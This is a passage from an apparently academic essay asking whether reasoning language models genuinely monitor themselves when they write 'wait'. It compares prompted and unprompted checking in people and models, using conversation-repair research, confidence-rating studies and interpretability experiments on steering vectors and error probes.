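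The disguised condition had an advantage, however. The answer that the researchers falsely attributed to each participant was the valid one if her original answer was wrong, and the most common invalid one if it was right. Everyone in the analysis therefore ended up with one of two answers, exactly one of which was valid, so guessing would have been right half of the time. The share of valid answers rose from 42 to 63 percent across both experiments, and guessing alone would account for 8 of those 21 points.

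These people still have a real ability to find flaws in their own reasoning, but they didn't use it until someone tricked them into it. It is harder to say whether they monitored themselves. They learned something about their own reasoning and acted on it, but they thought it was about another person's. Someone who rejects her own argument in this way learns nothing about her own habits, so she has no reason to be more careful next time.

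We might hesitate to call this self-monitoring because the participants didn't know whose argument they were judging. The fact that an experimenter asked them to judge it seems irrelevant. If a participant had recognized her own argument and then found the flaw in it, the experimenter would still have prompted the check, but most of the reason for hesitating would be gone.

### Who starts a repair and who makes it

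People also correct themselves all the time in ordinary speech, often with some help. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) studied this in recordings of natural conversations in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They use the word "repair" instead of "correction" because speakers also revise things that contain no obvious mistake. For example, one man says that the bell rang and immediately changes "the bell" to "the doorbell".

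They separate the person who starts a repair from the person who makes it. Either can be the speaker whose words need repairing or somebody else, and they found examples of all four combinations:

| | The speaker makes the repair | Someone else makes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker starts it | A woman says "this year" and adds "I mean this quarter" | A speaker can't think of a Mr. Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan" |
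| Someone else starts it | Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes it to "Well he was" | A speaker says that people were "playing around", and the listener changes it to "fooling around" |

In this scheme, the raspberry recount is a repair that someone else started and the model made. Schegloff and colleagues classify Dan's change to "Well he was" as self-repair even though Roger prompted it. They had no stake in the argument about language models. They labeled starting a repair and making it separately because a single label would have hidden how conversation works.

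One of their examples closely resembles the "raspberry" case. Some children are playing tag in the water, and Steven has to count to ten. After six he says "eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan repeats the sequence as a question, and he makes the same mistake again. Nancy then asks only "Eleven?" This time he says "Seven, eight, nine, ten", and Susan tells him that's better.

Steven repeated his error on his first re-check and corrected it on his second, after a prompt that singled out the wrong number. Schegloff and colleagues rank such prompts by how well they locate the trouble. "Huh?" doesn't locate it, a question such as "Who?" narrows it down, and repeating the faulty word narrows it further. A listener can be more specific still by offering an interpretation, as in "You mean Manhattan?" People prefer the stronger prompts and sometimes break off a weak one to use a stronger one. Even "Huh?"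 gives the speaker some evidence of trouble, because a listener normally says it only when something has gone wrong for her.

Listeners who notice a problem usually give the speaker a chance to fix it. They rarely interrupt to start a repair, and they often wait slightly longer than necessary after the speaker has finished. When they do speak, they mostly point out the problem and let the speaker correct it, even if they clearly know the answer. So repairs that a listener starts also tend to end with the speaker correcting herself.

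Budget forcing has no exact counterpart in this scheme. People typically start repairing their own speech in the middle of a turn, with a cut-off word or an "uh". A listener's prompt comes in the next turn, so everyone can tell who it came from. In budget forcing, the software puts its prompt inside the model's own turn, in the same place and form as a repair the model started.

Schegloff and colleagues' observations also give the self-initiation condition some support. They report that speakers start far more repairs than their listeners do, although they give no counts. They also remark that adults seem to correct children unusually often, and suggest that this is a temporary device for people who are still learning. They write that conversation requires people to be "adequate self-monitors and self-correctors as a condition of competence". A speaker who never fixed anything until someone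 said "Huh?" would not meet that standard. But the standard applies to speakers over many conversations, and it doesn't imply that Dan failed to correct himself when Roger prompted him.

### Asking people how sure they are

A strict self-initiation condition would also affect the main evidence that people monitor themselves at all, because that evidence comes from participants who rate their confidence because researchers ask them to. *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) notes that metacognition researchers typically ask for a rating on every trial. If people give higher ratings when they are right than when they are wrong, researchers conclude that they can monitor their own performance.

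Asking for a confidence rating can also change the performance it is supposed to measure, an effect known as reactivity. Li, Hu and colleagues had 28 students judge whether orange or blue covered more of a rectangle. On half of the trials, the students then rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and on the other half they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted. Accuracy was 82 percent on the trials with ratings and 79 percent on the others, and the typical decision took 1.74 seconds instead of 1.52.

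The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. The ratings raised that threshold, apparently because being asked about each decision made the students more cautious about the next one. Part of the gain therefore came from better first answers rather than from checking old ones. A forced "Wait" can't improve the first answer, because it comes after the language model has produced it.

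Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, confidence ratings after each decision affected neither accuracy nor speed. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, review studies in which asking people to monitor themselves helped, harmed or did not affect their performance, depending on the people and the task. In one experiment they describe, confidence ratings improved the reasoning scores of self-confident people and lowered those of unconfident people. In another, people who had rated their confidence as they answered were worse at estimating their overall performance afterward, apparently because the ratings drew their attention to what they already believed about themselves.

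Sometimes the effect doesn't seem to depend on monitoring. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, gave three groups of 34 people 12 visual puzzles. After each puzzle, one group rated how confident they were in their answer, another rated how confident they were that two colored squares matched, and the third rated to what extent the squares matched, without the word "confident". The average scores were almost the same (7.1, 7.2 and 6.9). But people who had expected to do well tended to score higher in both groups that saw the word "confident", including the one asked only about squares.

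In a follow-up, the usual question about confidence again affected people differently depending on what they expected of themselves, while a question about how "likely" their answer was to be correct had no clear effect. Double and Birney conclude that the word "confidence" itself was responsible, but this is uncertain because the two wordings didn't differ significantly from each other. Still, the colored squares are a useful warning when interpreting the effects of "Wait", since a prompt can change how well people do without making them examine their answers.

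### Prompted tests and the strict condition

Most of the tests of metacognition in language models described so far also rely on prompting. Theron's models stated their confidence because they were instructed to, and the control program in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* has to ask the model for its assessments.

If prompted monitoring is never self-monitoring, these tests don't measure self-monitoring in models or in people. Good confidence ratings would no longer be evidence that a model monitors itself, nor would Theron's finding that stated confidence barely reflects errors be evidence against it. For people, we would have to rely on unprompted signs, such as typists slowing down after a mistake.

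A defender can try to avoid this by treating prompted tests as indirect evidence. Someone who raises her arm when asked shows that she can raise it, and presumably she could also do so unasked. Similarly, a person who gives accurate ratings on request probably keeps track of her accuracy at other times.

Inferring unprompted monitoring from prompted success is often reasonable, but the inference can fail. The silent five-year-olds and the patients in the Hotel test could do what the researchers wanted when prompted, but didn't do it on their own. A defender of the strict condition would therefore need separate evidence of unprompted monitoring for every person and every model, and most studies of metacognition don't include it.

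### The ability to check and the tendency to start

The human cases support a limited lesson, which is that being able to check and tending to start a check are different things. Suppose that someone has made a mistake. Let a be the chance that she starts to check it without a prompt, and r the chance that she corrects it once she has started. The chance that she corrects it unprompted is then

a × r.

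A reliable prompt makes her check every time, which raises a to 1 and leaves r.

Suppose two writers each correct 12 of their 100 misprints when left alone. When their editor tells them to reread every line, the first corrects 60 and the second corrects 15. If rereading works equally well with and without the editor, the first had checked only 20 of her misprints on her own (12/0.60), while the second had checked 80 (12/0.15). The first therefore has a weak tendency to check, and the second has a weak ability to correct what he checks.

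The assumption that r stays the same may be wrong. Someone who rereads a sentence because it seemed odd to her already has an idea of where to look, which an editor's general order doesn't give her. A blind prompt may therefore understate how well a person checks unprompted. An informed prompt can overstate it, as Nancy's "Eleven?" would if we used it to estimate how often Steven corrects his own counting.

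The people in these studies also check things unprompted at other times, so the studies do not show that language models monitor themselves. The patients in the Hotel test presumably notice some of their mistakes at home, and the speakers in the recordings start most of their repairs themselves. When Dan changes his answer after Roger's question, he is using an ability that he also uses without Roger. His case therefore does not show that a system which checked only when prompted would be just like him.

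This suggests a weaker version of the self-initiation condition, in which a prompted check counts as self-monitoring if the system also sometimes starts such checks on its own. Dan's repair would count, as would most of the prompted checks that people make. Most of the research on confidence ratings would also still count as research on self-monitoring.

The weaker condition has an odd result in severe cases, though. Suppose one patient never reviews her goals unless she hears a tone, and another reviewed hers without a tone once last month. Both hear a tone, notice that they have neglected four tasks, and switch. The weaker condition counts only the second patient as monitoring herself, although both did the same thing in response to the same tone. It makes better sense as a condition for calling someone a self-monitor in general.

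Either way, the forced re-check alone is not enough to judge a model. Whether s1-32B's recount would satisfy the weaker condition depends on what the model does with other questions when the software lets it stop.

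## What starts a reasoning model's own re-checking

Reasoning models often write "Wait" without anyone inserting it. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was to begin a new paragraph of its trace with the word. The probability averaged 15.4 percent in traces that ended in a right answer and 25.8 percent in traces that ended in a wrong one.

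We would expect this difference if the model wrote "Wait" in response to its mistakes, but also if it wrote the word whenever a problem was hard, since hard problems lead to more wrong answers.

Every "Wait" a model writes depends trivially on the model's own state, but a state-timed check must depend on some sign of how the work is going. The argument from forced re-checks to spontaneous ones succeeds only if its fourth step rules out such a sign, so it depends on what happens inside the network before the word "Wait" appears.

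### Inside the network before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model, which means it was trained to imitate the reasoning traces of a stronger one. They compared it with its base model, which had learned to predict text but had no training in reasoning. They used a sparse crosscoder to break the activations of both models into 32,768 features, few of which are active at any one time.

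For each feature, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero just before the word "wait" would change the probability of that word. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. They then steered the model with each of these features by adding it to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote.

The experiment used a single problem, finding three prime numbers that add up to 100. Adding a feature that promotes "wait" often made the model write the word over and over, and subtracting the feature made the word disappear. The features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects. Some sent the model back to its initial approach, some made it keep writing that it didn't know, and some made it stop reasoning and answer.

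So the network's state before "wait" influences both whether the word appears and what kind of reasoning follows. But Troitskii and colleagues chose the features for their effect on the word, and did not test whether those features are more active after a mistake. The features could carry information about an error or simply be part of a habit.

The same uncertainty applies to steering a whole pattern of behavior. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons its approach and tries another. They computed a direction by averaging the activations around passages of backtracking and subtracting the overall average. Adding this direction made distilled models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

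Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, changed this method in two ways. They took the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. They also ran the base model on the distilled model's traces and computed a direction from the base model's activations.

Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it backtrack about as reliably as adding the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something that could set off backtracking, but only reasoning training connected it to that behavior. The direction has no significant overlap with the directions the network uses to output words like "wait", so it doesn't work just by making such words more likely as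 the next token.

There is only poor evidence that the direction represents a sense that something has gone wrong. Ward and colleagues found it active through much of the trace, often where no backtracking followed, and they also found backtracking where it was absent. They suspect the direction is one of several factors that work together.

One of their control experiments is also hard to interpret. Adding random noise to the activations made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though much less than adding the direction did, and the text apparently stayed coherent. Perhaps noise puts the model in an unusual state, and the model responds to unusual states by reconsidering. Or perhaps "Wait" is just a word the model tends to write when something disturbs its activations.

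### Signals that a model has but may not use

Other researchers first look for information about correctness and then examine what the model does with it, rather than starting with whatever promotes "wait".

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided reasoning traces into stretches, using words such as "wait" and "double-check" to mark where a new one began. Many stretches end with a possible answer, and the researchers trained a probe to estimate from the model's activations at that point whether the answer was right. On a set of competition problems, the probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.84. The method worked much worse on a version of Llama without reasoning training, so training on long traces may strengthen the signal of correctness.

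They then used the probe to stop the model early, ending the trace and accepting an answer once its estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6 percent and the model wrote 19 percent fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy was 88.2 percent and the model wrote about 24 percent fewer. Without early stopping, the model kept re-checking answers that were probably right, according to the probe of its own activations.

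But a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that researchers can read, as Agolli's distinction between contained and used information implies. A probe learns whichever pattern in the activations best predicts correctness, even if no later part of the network responds to it.

The early stopping results show that the model could use the signal better, but not that it ignores the signal. Testing that would require checking whether the model starts another stretch of reasoning more often after answers that the probe rates as wrong. The experiment measured tokens and accuracy instead.

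*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that a model's internal error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether solutions from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, were wrong. When asked, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The researchers tried to improve accuracy by steering against the error signal, choosing the attempt with the lowest error score, having the model revise its answers, and copying activations from right solutions into wrong ones. Steering gained at most four percentage points, and copying activations often made results much worse.

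This goes beyond the experiments, which tested whether the error signal could correct answers, not whether it makes the model re-check. The signal could start a re-check that fails.

It is also doubtful how much of the signal concerns errors. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step of a solution, when the model had often made no mistake yet, so it may have been picking up the difficulty of the problem. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts got higher error scores in four ordinary models, although the difference was slight in one. In the only reasoning model, wrong attempts got lower scores, but the difference was not significant. That comparison used only 14 problems, but a high probe score is clearly not enough to show that a model has detected a mistake.

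*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a signal that a model has and uses. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answered trivia questions without any reasoning trace. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether that answer was correct. The model rejected 32 percent of its wrong answers and about 2 percent of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 16.

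The activations at the line break just after the answer predicted which errors the model would reject, and did so better than its stated confidence. In this kind of network, later text can't affect earlier activations, so the model had computed this signal before it reached the request to check. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break brought back error detection.

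Gemma therefore assessed its answer unprompted, and used that assessment when someone later asked for one. This resembles the quiz contestant who feels that "Sydney" is wrong but reconsiders only when the quizmaster looks doubtful. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may use the same kind of signal to start backtracking, but they did not test this.

### A "wait" before the answer settles and one after

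If a model re-checks because its reasoning is going badly, we would expect "wait" to appear mainly before it has a good answer. Hwang and colleagues examined where the word appears by cutting each reasoning trace off at successive points, making the model answer immediately, and recording the probability it gave to the correct answer.

In traces that reach the correct answer, this probability tends to rise sharply at some point rather than gradually. The researchers call the steepest rise the probability jump. A "wait" before the jump, which they call a rethink "wait", often introduces an objection or another approach. A "wait" after the jump, which they call a recall "wait", typically introduces a double-check of an answer the model has already found.

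We can learn little from the two labels alone about what starts a re-check. The researchers can locate the jump only after the trace is complete, and a model that wrote "wait" every 200 tokens regardless of its progress would produce both kinds of "wait". A recall "wait" isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model may have good reason to check an answer that turns out to be right.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B, a close relative of s1-32B, was trained on about 1,000. In traces that ended correctly, s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many rethink "waits" as the DeepSeek model. But the DeepSeek model's rethink "waits" were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer.

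s1.1-32B seems to have learned to write "wait" from its smaller set of examples, but not to have learned equally well when to write it. Another possibility is that the DeepSeek model is better at reasoning after the word, whatever prompted it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, and that researchers would have to intervene on individual "waits" to find out what effect each one has.

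They also explain budget forcing by proposing that the jump occurs once the number of "waits" reaches an internal threshold. This is speculative and fits poorly with cases where a model repeats its previous answer after every insertion. Budget forcing also often inserts "Wait" in the position of a recall "wait", because many answers are already right when the model first tries to stop.

### A model that borrows its timing

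Researchers can also separate the ability to take a reasoning step from the decision to take it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model determines when to change its course.

They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories according to the activations behind them. One category might cover checking a result, and another doing a calculation. For each category, they then trained a direction in the base model's activations that made its next token more like the one the reasoning model would have written.

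Both models process the same text as the hybrid generates it. If both have the same most likely next token, the hybrid uses it. Otherwise, the software finds the category most active in the reasoning model and adds the matching direction to the base model, which then produces the token. A small additional network determines how strongly to steer.

The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy between the two models the hybrid recovered:

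recovery = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

With the base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, the hybrid solved 81.8 percent of the MATH500 problems. The base model alone solved 61.1 percent and the reasoning model 95.8 percent. The recovery is 20.7/34.7, or about 60 percent. Other pairs gave very different results on the same test:

| Reasoning model | Training in reasoning | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Recovery |
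|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 5.7% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, average recovery was about 76 percent for the four pairs trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for distilled models, but the results in their table average 11 percent only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled pairs average 8.5 percent.

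They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities that its base model already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones. They concede that their method may just be worse at finding the right directions for distilled models. The conclusion about reinforcement learning has fairly good support, because in the reinforcement-trained pairs the software steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens, too few to have dictated the solutions.

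The timing of the steering also mattered. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two of these pairs but steered at random positions, recovery fell from about 77 percent to 28 percent for the larger pair, and the smaller hybrid did worse than its base model. Choosing categories at random was also harmful, leaving recovery between 20 and 28 percent.

In the hybrid, the base model contributes much of the reasoning, but the reasoning model determines when to use it. The base model therefore resembles the patients in the Hotel test, except that their tones came at random, while the reasoning model's timing depends on the work in progress.

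In an ordinary reasoning model, one network both decides when to re-check and does the re-checking. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning mainly adds the decision about when to re-check, which budget forcing replaces with a fixed rule. A forced re-check therefore provides some evidence about a model's ability to re-check, but almost none about how training changed its timing.

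This doesn't yet show that the timing depends on errors. The categories cover every kind of reasoning step, so the recovered accuracy could come mostly from better calculation or planning. The decision to steer also depends on whether the two models disagree about the next token, and they might disagree for reasons unrelated to a mistake.

### Where the habit comes from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the usual example of a model that learned to re-check without anyone showing it how. Its developers rewarded it for correct answers in the required format and gave it no reasoning traces to imitate, but it still started writing "wait" and going back over its work.

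In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues reported that R1-Zero's base model already wrote re-checking passages before any reinforcement learning. Essential AI found a similar ability in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) by planting errors in reasoning and testing models at different stages of learning to predict text. Some models corrected the errors early in this training and improved as it continued.

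Base models differ in how often they check their own work, and this affects how much reinforcement learning improves them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared a Qwen model that already verified and backtracked with a Llama model that rarely did. The Qwen model improved much more under the same reinforcement learning. The Llama model caught up when the researchers trained it on examples of these behaviors before reinforcement learning, even when the examples reached wrong answers. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning seldom produces "wait" in a model that doesn't already use it.

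Some of the mechanisms for checking also exist before reinforcement learning. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's method to train a small Qwen model on a number puzzle, such as combining 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. The model learned to try one combination after another and label each as working or not.

Turning off three of the network's 576 attention heads (the parts that carry information from earlier text to the current position) stopped the model from recognizing correct solutions, so it kept searching indefinitely. Turning off three random heads did not have this effect. In the base model, a larger group of 33 heads played much the same role, but the three heads mattered less. Reinforcement learning seems to have concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer heads.

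This model checks and labels every attempt, whether right or wrong, so the start of a check carries no information about errors. The verdict does depend on the model's state, and it determines whether the model tries again.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to correct itself. *KG-Reasoner* (2026) inserted errors into correct chains of reasoning, followed each error with its correction, and trained a model on the result. The model answers questions by following links in a database.

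Something like re-checking can occur without words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason in their activations and write no trace. In 32 percent of multiple-choice questions, a model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another. In 72 percent of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Such a model can't be repeating a "wait" from its training text. However, a switch might reflect gradually accumulating evidence rather than a check.

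### Whether an instilled habit can be the model's own

A habit can still be one's own even if other people trained it. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children learn much of their control over their own thinking from other people. An adult first talks the child through a task. Later, the child talks herself through it aloud, and eventually silently.

Suppose a girl is doing a jigsaw puzzle with her father. Whenever she tries to force a piece into place, he asks whether the colors match. After a few weeks she asks herself the same question out loud, and a year later she pauses and looks without saying anything. On Vygotsky's account, this is how she learns to regulate her own activity. It would be strange to deny that the pause is hers because her father taught it to her.

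In the first case, she learned from her father a sense of when to ask. If she instead asked whether the colors matched after every piece, including the ones that obviously fit, she might have learned only his phrase. Asking every time might still help her, as double-checking helps the climbers, but her question would no longer suggest that she had noticed a problem.

The father responds to his daughter's own mistakes, and the two main kinds of training differ in how closely they resemble this. A distilled model learns from text in which "wait" follows another model's mistakes, which may not be the ones it tends to make itself. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it can strengthen "wait" where the word helps that model. This is closer to Vygotsky's account, although a reward for a right answer is much cruder than a parent's question about a particular piece. Reinforcement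 learning also doesn't reliably produce the habit, since changes of course stayed rare throughout training in the small models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro studied.

If a habit instilled by training can be the model's own, then the fact that a model learned to write "wait" in training doesn't settle whether it monitors itself. It matters more whether the model has learned when to check.

### A test of what starts a re-check

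To test this directly, researchers would first compare how often a model starts to re-check after faulty steps and after matching sound ones, without inserting anything. They would then disable the internal signal that distinguishes the two cases and repeat the comparison.

Kou and colleagues have done the first half, with planted arithmetic errors. The table sets their rounded rates for OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning beside three invented results from the second half:

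| | "Wait" after a faulty step | "Wait" after a sound step | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal intact | 74% | 25% | Re-checking depends on errors |
| Signal disabled, result A | 26% | 25% | The signal accounts for the difference |
| Signal disabled, result B | 74% | 25% | Something else starts the extra re-checks |
| Signal disabled, result C | 2% | 1% | The model has mostly lost the word |

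Result C is a real danger because subtracting one of the features that promote "wait" in the study by Troitskii and colleagues removes the word whether or not the feature carries any information about errors. Researchers would also have to disable a random direction of the same size to check whether any disturbance has the same effect, since noise made Ward's model write "Wait" more often.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of four reasoning models. Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace in 42.7 percent of grade-school problems and 81.9 percent of competition problems. The other three, all distilled models, recovered within the trace in fewer than 6 percent of the grade-school problems. More often, their traces ended with a wrong result but their final answers were right. In one case,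 the trace concluded that the answer was $20, and the model then answered $18.

The researchers compared activations during these silently corrected answers with activations during ordinary ones, and took the average difference as a "critique vector". Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the grade-school problems with planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50 percent. On the same kind of problem without planted errors, subtracting it cost only about 7 points, so it did more than make the model worse at arithmetic. (The starting accuracy there was 57.7 percent, which is oddly lower than with the errors.)

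This experiment suppresses something that helps a model recover from errors, but it measures final accuracy, not how often a re-check begins. It also takes the vector from the final answer, after the trace has ended, and doesn't count re-checks after comparable steps without errors. Lee and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues also interfere with a signal that a model uses for checking. However, the model in Lee and colleagues' experiment checks every attempt anyway, and Kumaran and colleagues ask the model to check.

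Planted errors also make the test too easy. In the study by Phan and colleagues, the four models corrected their own mistakes on grade-school problems in only about 5 to 11 percent of final answers. A fairer test would start from a trace containing the model's own mistake and correct that one step to create the matching sound version. Researchers could then run Kou and colleagues' comparison on both versions, with the candidate signal intact and with it disabled.
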